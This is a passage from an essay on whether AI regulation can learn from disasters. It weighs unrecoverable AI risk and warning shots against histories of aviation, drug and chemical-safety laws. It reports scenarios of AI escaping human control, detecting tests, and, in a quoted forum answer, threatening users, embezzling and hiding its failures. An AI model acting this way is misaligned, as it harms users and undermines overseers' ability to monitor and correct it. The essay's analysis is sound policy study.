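Correcting the harm in time depends on how fast AI spreads compared with how fast governments act. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where regulation did not prevent it. But they accept that regulators might act too late if adoption became fast enough, and that slow regulation is a problem even at the present speed.

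## The case that AI cannot afford to learn from disaster

People can learn from a disaster only if some of them survive it and can still act on what they learned. Congress took 36 years from the first deadly steamboat explosion to pass an effective boiler law, but even the worst explosion did no harm to the country's ability to pass laws or build better boats. Some people who study AI argue that some of its harms might be unrecoverable, meaning so large or lasting that nobody could correct the mistake. Such a harm could come first, or it could follow smaller accidents that people had misunderstood. A government that waited for a disaster before making rules might then be unable to make them.

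### Errors that nobody can learn from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. An endurable risk, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons, may cause great destruction, but people can repair the damage or live with it. A terminal risk kills its victims or cripples them for good. Bostrom called a risk that is both global and terminal an existential risk. It would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit what that life could become.

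Bostrom wrote of existential risks, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He argued that people have to foresee the danger, act before it appears and accept the cost. He added that people developed their institutions and attitudes to danger through long experience of epidemics, wars and accidents, so those institutions and attitudes may be a poor guide to a danger nobody has seen.

Bostrom's first man-made example is the 1945 atomic bomb test. Some of the people who built the bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, a question nobody could have settled by trial and error. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people can only base decisions on what they know at the time.

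Bostrom's premise is close to true by definition, since a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no one to learn from it. People disagree about whether AI could cause such a catastrophe, and whether it might do so before they had learned enough from smaller harms to prevent it.

The possibility that researchers discuss most is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to important computers or infrastructure to do damage. The report judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas, and AI has advanced a long way since. It also found that some experts think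 human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never be capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Warnings that don't come or that mislead

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that smaller accidents would give people fair warning before any unrecoverable harm from AI. They argue that danger may not grow in step with ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's) would not destroy a tenth of the planet, and it may do nothing clearly alarming while people can still stop it.

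An AI capable of killing everyone would also be unlikely to make a clumsy attempt that people could foil. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect any visible disaster to come from a much weaker system, so people could easily draw a different lesson from it. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with the help of AI, the companies might say that misuse was the real danger, and that they had to quickly build an AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they might say that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick.

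Yudkowsky and Soares also think that engineers can learn from a failure only if they were already close to success. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers knew the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, and saw that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. NASA later landed astronauts on the Moon in six of seven attempts. AI developers can't trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause in the same way. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot work out how a particular input leads to a particular output.

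Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a small AI disaster could lead to strict rules on superintelligence, even if the disaster had little to do with superintelligence. They cite the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the Iraqi government had little to do with the attacks. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow that government, and the attacks gave them an excuse. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, since the proposal came before the event.

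### Eight conditions for a useful warning

In 2026, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned doubts like these into a list of eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to bring about effective action. They applied the list to several possible events, including a pandemic that somebody starts with the help of AI. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants an immediate halt to more advanced general AI.

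The event must be likely, and the MIRI researchers think this one is plausible because AI systems have already increased the number of people who could develop a dangerous pathogen. Companies' safeguards are imperfect, and nobody knows how to safeguard a model that anyone can download and alter.

It must also be timely, happening while people can still prevent something worse. The researchers are less confident about this condition. A severe pandemic could absorb governments' attention for years while barely slowing AI developers.

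A warning should be visceral enough to make an impression, sudden enough that people don't gradually get used to it, and unexpected enough to make them reconsider what they believed. A pandemic would easily meet these conditions.

For a disaster to lead to AI regulation, people must first believe that AI was materially involved, whether or not it was. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and nobody has established where the 1918 influenza pandemic began. Showing that AI had helped cause a pandemic would be harder still, because a pathogen designed with AI might look like a natural one. An AI company could search its records for relevant conversations, but it might not have kept them, or might prefer to conceal what it found. A competent attacker would divide the work among several accounts and models, or avoid monitored models.

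The event must also cause a backlash against further AI development, and a pandemic might do the reverse. Doctors and scientists would probably use AI to fight the disease, and governments could conclude that they needed more AI. Finally, a legitimate policy must be available, with advocates in a position to push it. The researchers did not grade events on this condition, because it depends mostly on earlier work by campaigners and officials.

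People would more readily attribute a cyberattack on the power or water supply to AI, since attackers already use it. But people may have grown used to cyberattacks by then, and the obvious response would be to buy more AI for defence. The researchers conclude that quite possibly no warning shot will produce an adequate response.

The steamboat record suggests that their list is too strict. When the *Moselle* blew up in 1838, steamboat boilers had been killing people for 22 years, so the explosion can't have been very unexpected. It didn't turn Americans against steamboats either, but Congress still passed a law, though a weak one. The MIRI researchers require a backlash because they want to stop the most advanced AI development. A government that only wanted to inspect or license developers could do so with less public anger.

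The list also seems to conflict with Elmore's view that a warning works only if people already know what it would mean. The two are compatible if people know what kind of event should alarm them but don't expect to see it.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple formula helps show where the two sides disagree. Let q be the probability that a serious AI accident is unrecoverable, and let k be the number of serious accidents a society must go through before it has rules that work. The society survives one accident with probability 1 − q. If the accidents are independent, it survives all k with probability (1 − q)^k.

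Suppose society needs three accidents before it makes rules. If q is 0.1%, the chance of getting through all three is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.7%. If q is 10%, the chance falls to 73%, so there is more than one chance in four that society never gets its rules. The table also includes a society that learns much more slowly. Boilers exploded on the western rivers in each of the 27 years before the Act of 1852, so a society that learned no faster than Congress did would have a k of about 30.

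| Probability that an accident is unrecoverable (q) | 1 accident needed | 3 accidents needed | 30 accidents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 74% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 4% |

Supporters of trial and error believe that q is tiny, at least for the accidents likely to come first. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that q becomes high as systems approach superintelligence, and their doubts about warning shots imply that k is large too. Two people who agree on q can still disagree about policy if one expects governments to learn after three accidents and the other after thirty. q must be below about 1 in 300 to give at least a 99% chance of getting through three accidents.

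The formula assumes that q is the same for every accident and that the accidents are independent. In reality, q would probably change. If AI became more capable between accidents and q rose from 0.1% to 1% and then to 10%, the chance of surviving all three would be 89%. But q might fall instead if developers learned from each accident without waiting for a law. The accidents might not be independent either, because many products run on the same few models and could share a fault.

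The value of k can also vary. People can learn from a near-miss or a laboratory experiment, and k would be zero for a government that acted on forecasts alone. The formula also ignores deaths in the recoverable accidents, the benefits that early rules might prevent, and the possibility that the rules don't work.

### The evidence dilemma and the cost of waiting

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, but researchers need time to study their effects, and a major law usually takes years. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, which can become entrenched. Waiting for conclusive evidence, however, may leave people exposed to serious harm.

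The evidence is slow to arrive, partly for technical reasons. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests. Models have also become better at detecting when they are being tested, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. AI companies have other evidence of what went wrong during development, but they often have commercial reasons not to publish it.

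Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) goes somewhat further. It grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's request for expert advice after he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, Newsom called for "proactive guardrails" but did not want rules that lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

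Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes more than past harm. Like Krueger, they give nuclear weapons as an example. Policymakers can also use simulations, comparisons with earlier technologies, and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave.

Their argument against waiting begins with the internet. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the network. He lost control of it, and within a day it had infected between 5 and 10 per cent of them. Researchers had warned about weak security long before that, but policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time, and the weaknesses were still there when the internet became a commercial network. By then they were very hard to remove, which illustrates the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is hard to change once it is widely used.

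Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the harm of delay with the Stern Review, a study of climate change for the British government. It estimated that failing to act would cost at least 5 per cent of world output every year, and perhaps as much as 20 per cent, while cutting emissions would cost about 1 per cent. They also cite seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, but the federal government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. American regulators estimate that belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year. Bommasani and colleagues think AI is changing far too quickly for a debate of that length.

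These examples show that waiting can do a lot of damage, but not that it can kill everyone. Humanity survived insecure computers and cars without seat belts, and eventually improved both. The climate comparison also depends on physical models that scientists could check against measurements. Nobody has an equally reliable model of the damage AI might do, so governments can't yet make a similar calculation. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't know whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but that inaction would be extremely harmful if they are.

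### How well the argument holds up

Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor object that any value for q is guesswork, because nobody has ever observed an AI catastrophe of this kind. Bostrom unintentionally illustrated the problem in 2002, when he ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability. He put the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

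The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, doubts that q is above zero. He argues that humans aren't powerful enough to build something that could wipe out humanity, and are strong enough to recover from the errors that come with normal scientific progress. The claim about recovery fits the historical record, but that record is biased, because any society still around to examine its past will find that it recovered from everything.

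Tokson replies to the charge of guesswork by dividing the risk into parts that can be estimated separately and then multiplied. These are the chances that developers will build an AI more capable than people, that its goals will conflict with human interests, and that it would then destroy humanity. Each part has some precedent. For the last, he cites the effect of humans on less capable species, which now die out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. He also cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equivalent.

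That figure covers the whole future of AI rather than a single accident, so it is not an estimate of q. It is also only a rough guess, because it is the product of three rough guesses. But Tokson is right that uncertainty is no reason to ignore the danger. A legislator who disregards q because nobody can measure it is in effect guessing that it is zero.

A different objection is that AI will cause plenty of smaller harms first. In answer to a question on the forum LessWrong, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, one writer predicts that AI systems will fail on a large scale in ways that look malicious, with AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users, and AI soldiers deserting. The writer expects such events to convince most people that there is a serious problem.

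This is a good reason to think that q will be low for the early accidents, but it is weaker evidence about k. The MIRI researchers worry that people get used to harm that increases slowly, as Americans apparently did with boilers. The same forum answer predicts that the systems will try to cover up their failures, so investigators might learn about only the systems that hid them badly.

The third objection is that early rules carry risks too, as Wildavsky argued about technology in general. For example, some governments regulate AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it use more computing power each time it answers, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may make the thresholds less effective. Tokson's advice to choose the policy with the least bad worst case doesn't settle whether to regulate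 early, because a strict rule could also have a terrible worst case, such as letting a more reckless country take the lead. Tokson accepts that policymakers might reject a rule if they think the lost benefits outweigh the harms.

Bommasani and colleagues answer this objection by favouring measures that produce evidence, including the disclosure, whistleblower and incident-reporting rules that Narayanan and Kapoor also want. Such rules are fairly easy to change if they turn out badly, and they should help governments learn from fewer accidents. In the illustration, they reduce k but do much less to reduce q. To reduce q, governments would probably have to restrict the most dangerous systems, as MIRI wants, and a mistaken rule of that kind would do the most harm.

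Physicists faced a version of this choice when some people speculated that particle accelerators might create a small black hole or set off some other process that would destroy the Earth. Bostrom recounts the fairly reassuring reply that cosmic rays have long been colliding in nature with far more energy than any accelerator of the time could produce, without destroying the Earth. Physicists could therefore judge the danger without banning the experiments or simply hoping for the best. AI developers have no comparable reply. The closest natural experiment may be Tokson's example of what happened to other species when humans arrived, and it isn't reassuring.

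## Aviation and medicines: rules after crashes and poisonings

People who say that safety rules are written in blood are most often thinking of airliners and medicines. In both industries, a regulator can now keep a product off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, and popular histories link each step towards that power to a particular crash or poisoning. Most of the dates are right, but the histories are less reliable about which changes the deaths caused, and the first aviation law hardly fits the saying.

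### An industry that asked for rules

Before 1926 the United States had almost no federal rules for civil flying. A few states had their own, starting with Connecticut in 1911, but in most places anybody could buy an Army surplus biplane and sell rides in it. Crashes often killed stunt flyers and airmail pilots, usually one or two at a time.

President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. According to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, Congress passed it at the urging of industry leaders, who believed that aircraft would never reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards. They wanted the public to trust flying enough to pay for it. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that the act's opponents distrusted government interference or preferred to leave the matter to the states.

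The Act's timing owed more to a quarrel about military aircraft. Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)* recounts that Coolidge feared a House committee would recommend a single department for all military and civil aviation, as Brigadier General Billy Mitchell was demanding. Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which interviewed about 100 witnesses in a few weeks and reported two weeks before the committee did. It recommended federal licences for pilots and federal inspection of aircraft. A disaster played some part, though it involved a military airship and the Act dealt with civil aircraft. Coolidge appointed the board nine days after the Navy's *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm in September 1925, killing 14 of its crew.

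William MacCracken, a lawyer and pilot who had helped to write the Act, became the first federal aviation regulator. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, on the last day of 1926 he issued rules that required licences for aircraft in interstate commerce and for their pilots and mechanics. Anyone who failed to apply faced a $500 fine. The Act founded a safety regime, and this was close to a case of rules coming before disaster. Flying had killed people for years, but airlines barely existed, so no airliner crash had yet killed enough people to count as a disaster.

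### From a senator's death to the Grand Canyon

On 6 May 1935 a TWA airliner crashed near Atlanta, Missouri, killing five of the eight people aboard, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce, which had succeeded MacCracken's office, blamed the weather forecast and mistakes by the pilot and the airline's ground staff. But the Bureau ran the navigational aids on the route, so it was investigating itself. A Senate committee under Royal Copeland of New York held its own inquiry and in June 1936 blamed faulty navigational aids. Time's *Transport Safety Search* describes five days of testimony in which witnesses condemned the Bureau almost unanimously.

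Congress replaced the Bureau with an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority in June 1938, three years after the crash. The Civil Aeronautics Act also dealt with the conflict of interest that the Cutting inquiry had exposed, by giving accident investigation to a separate three-member board.

A commission created by Congress had called for an independent authority in January 1935, before the crash, and *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)* treats that recommendation as the origin of the law. Bills to carry it out made little progress for years because the Post Office and the Commerce Department both stood to lose influence, according to Time's *Transport*. Airlines wanted the law, partly because the new Authority would control routes and fares and so protect them from price competition.

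Krueger expects politicians to act sooner against a danger that threatens their own lives. The Cutting crash supports this only slightly, because it led quickly to an inquiry but not to a law.

The next major Act followed a series of collisions. On 30 June 1956, two airliners that had left Los Angeles within minutes of each other collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The crews were flying outside the controlled airways, where pilots had to spot other aircraft for themselves. Congress responded by funding radar and, in 1957, creating a temporary board to plan a modern air traffic control system. In April and May 1958, military jets collided with two more airliners, over Nevada and Maryland, killing another 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for a single aviation agency the day after the Maryland collision, and President Eisenhower signed it on 23 August.

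The Federal Aviation Act came only three months after the Maryland collision, but 26 months after the better-remembered one at the Grand Canyon. The Act put one agency in charge of the airspace that civil and military aircraft shared, which directly addressed the cause of the 1958 collisions. Monroney could move quickly because Edward Curtis, an adviser to Eisenhower, had recommended such an agency in May 1957, after a study he began in February 1956, before any of these collisions.

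### The "tombstone agency"

The 1958 Act required the new agency, now the FAA, to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Critics thought this dual role made it slow. Washington Monthly (1979) reported that government auditors had found the FAA took an average of 24 months to issue a final rule after approving work on it. Some rules took more than five years.

The best-known version of the charge dates from June 1996, a month after a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. Mary Schiavo, the Transportation Department's inspector general, told a congressional hearing that people called the FAA "the tombstone agency" because it waited for a major loss of life before changing anything. Barry Popik's *Tombstone Agency*, a page on the history of the phrase, reproduces a newspaper's account of her testimony.

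The ValuJet fire supports her view. It began in a cargo hold that had no smoke detector or extinguisher. In 1988 a fire had broken out in a similar hold on an American Airlines jet, which landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended detectors and extinguishers. The FAA refused because of the cost and required them only after the ValuJet crash.

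Schiavo blamed this kind of decision on cost-benefit analysis. In Government Executive's *Flight Safety Worth the Price* (1997), she recalls an FAA official telling her that the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie had cost $1 billion, while trying to prevent another would cost $5 billion over ten years. On those figures, the measures would pay for themselves only if they prevented five such bombings in a decade. A White House commission found that safety rules in general became harder to justify as flying became safer. American airlines had fewer than 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures, so even a good rule could prevent very few deaths. The commission advised against deciding on safety rules by cost alone.

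Congress had already acted on the complaint about the FAA's dual mandate. In October 1996 it removed the wording about promoting aviation, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*.

Schiavo's charge is too broad, though. The FAA issues hundreds of orders a year to inspect or repair particular aircraft types, many of them because a mechanic found a crack or a part failed without hurting anyone. Pilots have also voluntarily reported close calls since the 1970s. The charge holds up better for expensive rules that apply to every airline, because the cost falls on a few companies that can lobby against them, as Wilson described.

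### The 737 MAX and the Potomac

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a faulty reading from a single sensor led new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing employees had done much of the work of certifying the aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and Congress had expanded that practice in a law signed 24 days before the first crash.

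After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the fleet only after a second crash.

In December 2020, 21 months after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems like the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The FAA must also approve the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. Congress had no finished bill when the crashes happened, and it spent much of those 21 months investigating what had gone wrong.

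On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over the Potomac near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The controller had twice let the helicopter crew take responsibility for seeing and avoiding the jet, much as pilots had relied on their own eyes over the Grand Canyon. He also told the crew to pass behind the jet, but they missed those words because somebody in the helicopter had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, the NTSB's chair told Congress (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

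The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* attributes the collision to the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to review its own data or act on recommendations. Shepardson reported that the head of the FAA planned to tell senators that the agency had the data but had failed to act on it.

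One of the ignored recommendations was that the FAA require ADS-B In, a system that shows pilots the aircraft around them. The NTSB has wanted this requirement since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). Aircraft in busy airspace must already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, though certain military flights are exempt.

In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill requiring ADS-B In and narrowing the military exemption. The bill failed in the House in February 2026, when a vote of 264 to 133 in favour fell one vote short of the required two-thirds. The main sticking point between the two chambers was the requirement for ADS-B In, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). The bill also worried the armed forces, which wanted to keep some flights hidden for security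 reasons. In April the House passed its own version by 396 to 10, with a deadline of the end of 2031 for the equipment (DLA Piper, *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act*, 2026). On 17 November, more than 21 months after the collision, negotiators announced a deal on civilian aircraft, but they still had to settle the military provisions and there was still no law (Funk, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026).

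After the 2025 midair collision that killed 67 people, the FAA acted without waiting for a new statute. It quickly restricted helicopters around the airport and later stopped controllers from relying only on pilots to see and avoid each other. But *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision* (Funk, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NTSB was still dissatisfied with the FAA's response to a third of the 33 recommendations the agency had received. Once a safety regime exists, much of the response to a disaster takes place within it, so a count of new statutes would miss changes like these.

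### Contaminated antitoxin and a poisonous elixir

In the autumn of 1901, 13 children in St Louis died of tetanus after doctors gave them diphtheria antitoxin that the city's health department had made from the blood of a horse with tetanus. In Camden, New Jersey, nine children died of tetanus after smallpox vaccinations. No federal law regulated how such products were made.

On 1 July 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Biologics Control Act, the first entry in the list of major drug laws in *History of Federal Regulation*. Anyone who sold vaccines, serums or antitoxins across state lines needed a federal licence and had to admit inspectors. German officials had tested diphtheria antitoxin since the 1890s, which gave Congress a model to follow. Large manufacturers supported the law, which would burden their careless competitors more than themselves. The law established federal regulation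 within nine months of the deaths, but only for this one class of medicines.

Congress regulated other medicines through a food and drug law in 1906, after journalists exposed abuses in the food industry. The law covered impure products and false labels. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist behind it, expected his chemists to find violations and explain them to the makers, who would then correct them (Junod 2018, in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*). The law did not require anyone to show that a new drug was safe.

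In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and effective drug against infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its safety. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children.

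Selling an untested poison as a medicine was not itself an offence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize Massengill's Elixir Sulfanilamide because its label was false. "Elixir" meant that a medicine contained alcohol, and this one contained none. If the company had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no legal power to seize it.

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since 1933. *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, from the FDA, lists what the agency wanted, including a ban on false claims that a drug cured disease, control of cosmetics and advertising, and a clear right to inspect factories. Patent-medicine makers and newspapers that relied partly on their advertisements fought the bill. Legislators also disagreed about whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising. The Senate passed versions in 1935 and March 1937,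 but neither became law. The book *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* presents the process as a five-year battle between interest groups.

After the poisonings, mothers of dead children wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, and women's organisations campaigned for the strongest possible law, according to the American Council on Science and Health. Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, two days after the Civil Aeronautics Act. Senator Royal Copeland, who had led the inquiry into Cutting's death, sponsored the drug bill.

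Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin (2007) studied this law in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* to examine how tragedies lead to regulation. They write that scholars commonly describe new regulatory statutes as following crises, tragedies or scandals. They point out that these words cover very different events, from a book or a sudden gas leak to an epidemic that builds slowly.

The bill the Senate passed in March 1937 already contained most of what the FDA had sought since 1933, but it did not require companies to prove a new drug safe before selling it. Copeland introduced that requirement in December, after the poisonings, and Congress added it to the older bill. The deaths therefore explain the law's most important provision and very probably when it passed, but not most of its other provisions.

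FDA officials also helped bring about the new provision after the deaths by investigating the case and asking for control over new drugs. Carpenter's later history of the agency documents how its officials exploited such opportunities to expand their influence, according to Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*.

The Cry Wolf Project's *Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* describes the act as the first law to require testing of drugs before sale. A company had to send the FDA evidence that a drug was safe, but it did not need the agency's approval and could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected.

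### One drug, two countries

Those 60 days were enough to keep thalidomide off the American market. The drug was a sedative that a West German company had sold since 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. When an American company applied to sell it in September 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey found the evidence of safety incomplete. The company sent more, but she still found it incomplete, and each submission restarted the 60 days. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. There were only a few cases in the United States, where the American company had given tablets to doctors for trials.

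Senator Estes Kefauver had meanwhile been investigating the high price of medicines. His 1961 bill would have forced companies to license new drugs to competitors after three years. By June 1962, other senators had greatly weakened the bill with the White House's agreement. In July the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story, and within three months Congress had passed a stronger bill without any votes against it. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

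Congress dropped the compulsory licences and instead required companies to get the FDA's positive approval before selling a new drug, and to prove in controlled studies that it worked. Critics later blamed these requirements for slower drug approval. Proof that a drug worked would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The idea of requiring such proof came from Kefauver's hearings, where doctors had complained that companies sold useless medicines. Thalidomide thus led Congress to strengthen rules that had just succeeded, partly by adding one aimed at a different problem.

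When thalidomide went on sale in Britain in 1958, companies could sell a new medicine there without showing any official that it was safe. The drug stayed on sale until December 1961. In 1963 the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs under Sir Derrick Dunlop, a physician. Drug companies promised not to sell a new medicine without the committee's clearance, and from 1964 doctors reported suspected side effects to it on yellow cards. Parliament made licensing compulsory in the Medicines Act 1968, which came into force in 1971.

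After the same disaster, the United States passed a law in less than a year, while Britain took almost seven. Kefauver already had a bill before Congress, which explains some of the difference. The United States also had less to do because it already had an agency reviewing medicines, and Britain's voluntary scheme probably made a law less urgent there.

### How much the waiting bills mattered

| Law | What came before it | Was a proposal waiting? | Effect |
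|---|---|---|---|
| Biologics Control Act, 1902 | 22 children dead of tetanus | A foreign model | Founded |
| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Requests from the industry | Yes | Founded |
| Civil Aeronautics Act, 1938 | Cutting crash, 5 dead | Yes | Tightened |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Elixir, 105 dead | Yes, but without safety review | Founded safety review of new drugs |
| Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | Three collisions, 189 dead | Yes | Tightened |
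| US drug law, 1962 | Thalidomide, mostly abroad | Yes, on prices | Tightened |
| Medicines Act, 1968 (UK) | Thalidomide | No | Founded |
| Aircraft certification law, 2020 | Two crashes, 346 dead | No | Tightened |

The number of deaths does not predict how quickly Congress passed a law. Congress acted eight months after the elixir killed 105 people, and 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash. Whether a bill was already pending is a better predictor. Pending bills mattered at least as much as the deaths to the aviation laws of 1938 and 1958 and the drug law of 1962, because they supplied most of what Congress passed. The deaths mattered more to the 1902 law and to the 1938 requirement for drug safety review, which Congress had not been close to adopting.

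But a proposal could also wait years after people had died. The plan for an independent aviation authority was ready before Cutting's crash, but Congress didn't act until three years after it. ADS-B In had been on the NTSB's list for 17 years when the aircraft collided over the Potomac. In both cases, some of the resistance came from inside the government. In the 1930s it came from departments that stood to lose influence, and in 2026 it came from the military. The airlines had wanted the 1938 Act.

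## Chemical plants: Flixborough, Seveso, Bhopal and the laws that followed

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act became law on 31 July 1974, eight weeks after an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, Lincolnshire, killed 28 people (Spencer, 2024, *50 years of the Health and Safety at Work Act*). But the Bill was older than the explosion. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens had called for a single national authority for workplace safety, and all the main parties agreed that something should be done. The Conservatives introduced a Bill in January 1974 but lost it when Parliament dissolved the next month (Commercial Motor, *An outline of the new law*). Labour's Michael Foot presented a similar one on 21 March, according to Hansard (1974), the record of parliamentary debates.

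The Flixborough explosion at most hurried the Health and Safety at Work Act along. It had more influence on a separate set of rules for the small number of sites where an accident can kill people living or working nearby. These rules took much longer to write. They later spread across Europe under the name of Seveso, an Italian town where a chemical release killed nobody at the time.

### Flixborough: a danger that nobody had listed

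The Flixborough works made a raw material for nylon by pumping hot cyclohexane, a liquid that burns much like petrol, through a row of reactors. In March 1974 one reactor cracked. The staff removed it and joined the reactors on either side with a by-pass pipe. The works engineer had recently left, and no mechanical engineer on the site was qualified to deal with a novel problem of this kind, according to the report of the court of inquiry, the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975). On Saturday 1 June the pipe gave way, and the escaping vapour formed a cloud that exploded.

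Eighteen of the 28 dead were in the control room, which stood very close to the reactors. The blast also damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories. The court thought the toll would have been much higher on a weekday or in a more crowded place.

Officials had foreseen the danger. Two days later, Foot told the House of Commons that factory inspectors had been worried for some time about the growing risk from new technologies (Hansard). *Major Hazards* (Williams 1992), a history by an official of the Health and Safety Executive, traces these warnings to the Chief Inspector's annual reports for 1967 and 1971. The inspectors had also been working since 1969 on a procedure for advising local planners about dangerous factories.

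Sir Bernard Braine, a Conservative MP, had been warning Parliament since 1970 about Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where about 30,000 of his constituents lived beside large stores of oil, gas and chemicals, including 1,200 tons of cyclohexane. Successive governments had also approved two new oil refineries. In a debate on 18 June 1974, recorded in Hansard, he complained that nobody in authority had taken notice until Flixborough. In the same debate David Watkins, a Labour MP, proposed requiring planners to get the consent of the new Health and Safety Commission before approving a dangerous plant, but Parliament left his clause out of the Act.

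The existing rules on storage had failed. The Flixborough works held 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane without a licence from the local authority, which had licensed only 7,000 gallons of naphtha and 1,500 of gasoline there. The unlicensed storage did not cause the explosion, but the court called such a licensing system "clearly useless". Under that system, the government would have had to locate the most dangerous sites before it could inspect them.

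On 27 June Foot announced a committee of experts on the hazards of large plants. The committee began work in January 1975, and its first report, in 1976, proposed a three-part strategy. As Williams describes it, operators holding more than a set quantity of a listed substance would identify themselves to the authorities. They would then assess what could go wrong and take precautions. Planners and emergency services would reduce the harm from any accident that still happened, for example by keeping houses away from the site.

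The government did not issue regulations requiring operators to notify it of dangerous sites until 1982, eight years after the explosion. Foot had told MPs that the Act would allow the licensing of some plants, but the regulations required only notification. The government had meant to follow them with rules requiring operators of the largest sites to survey their own hazards, but it changed its plans when the European Commission announced its own law.

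### Seveso: sixteen days to an evacuation

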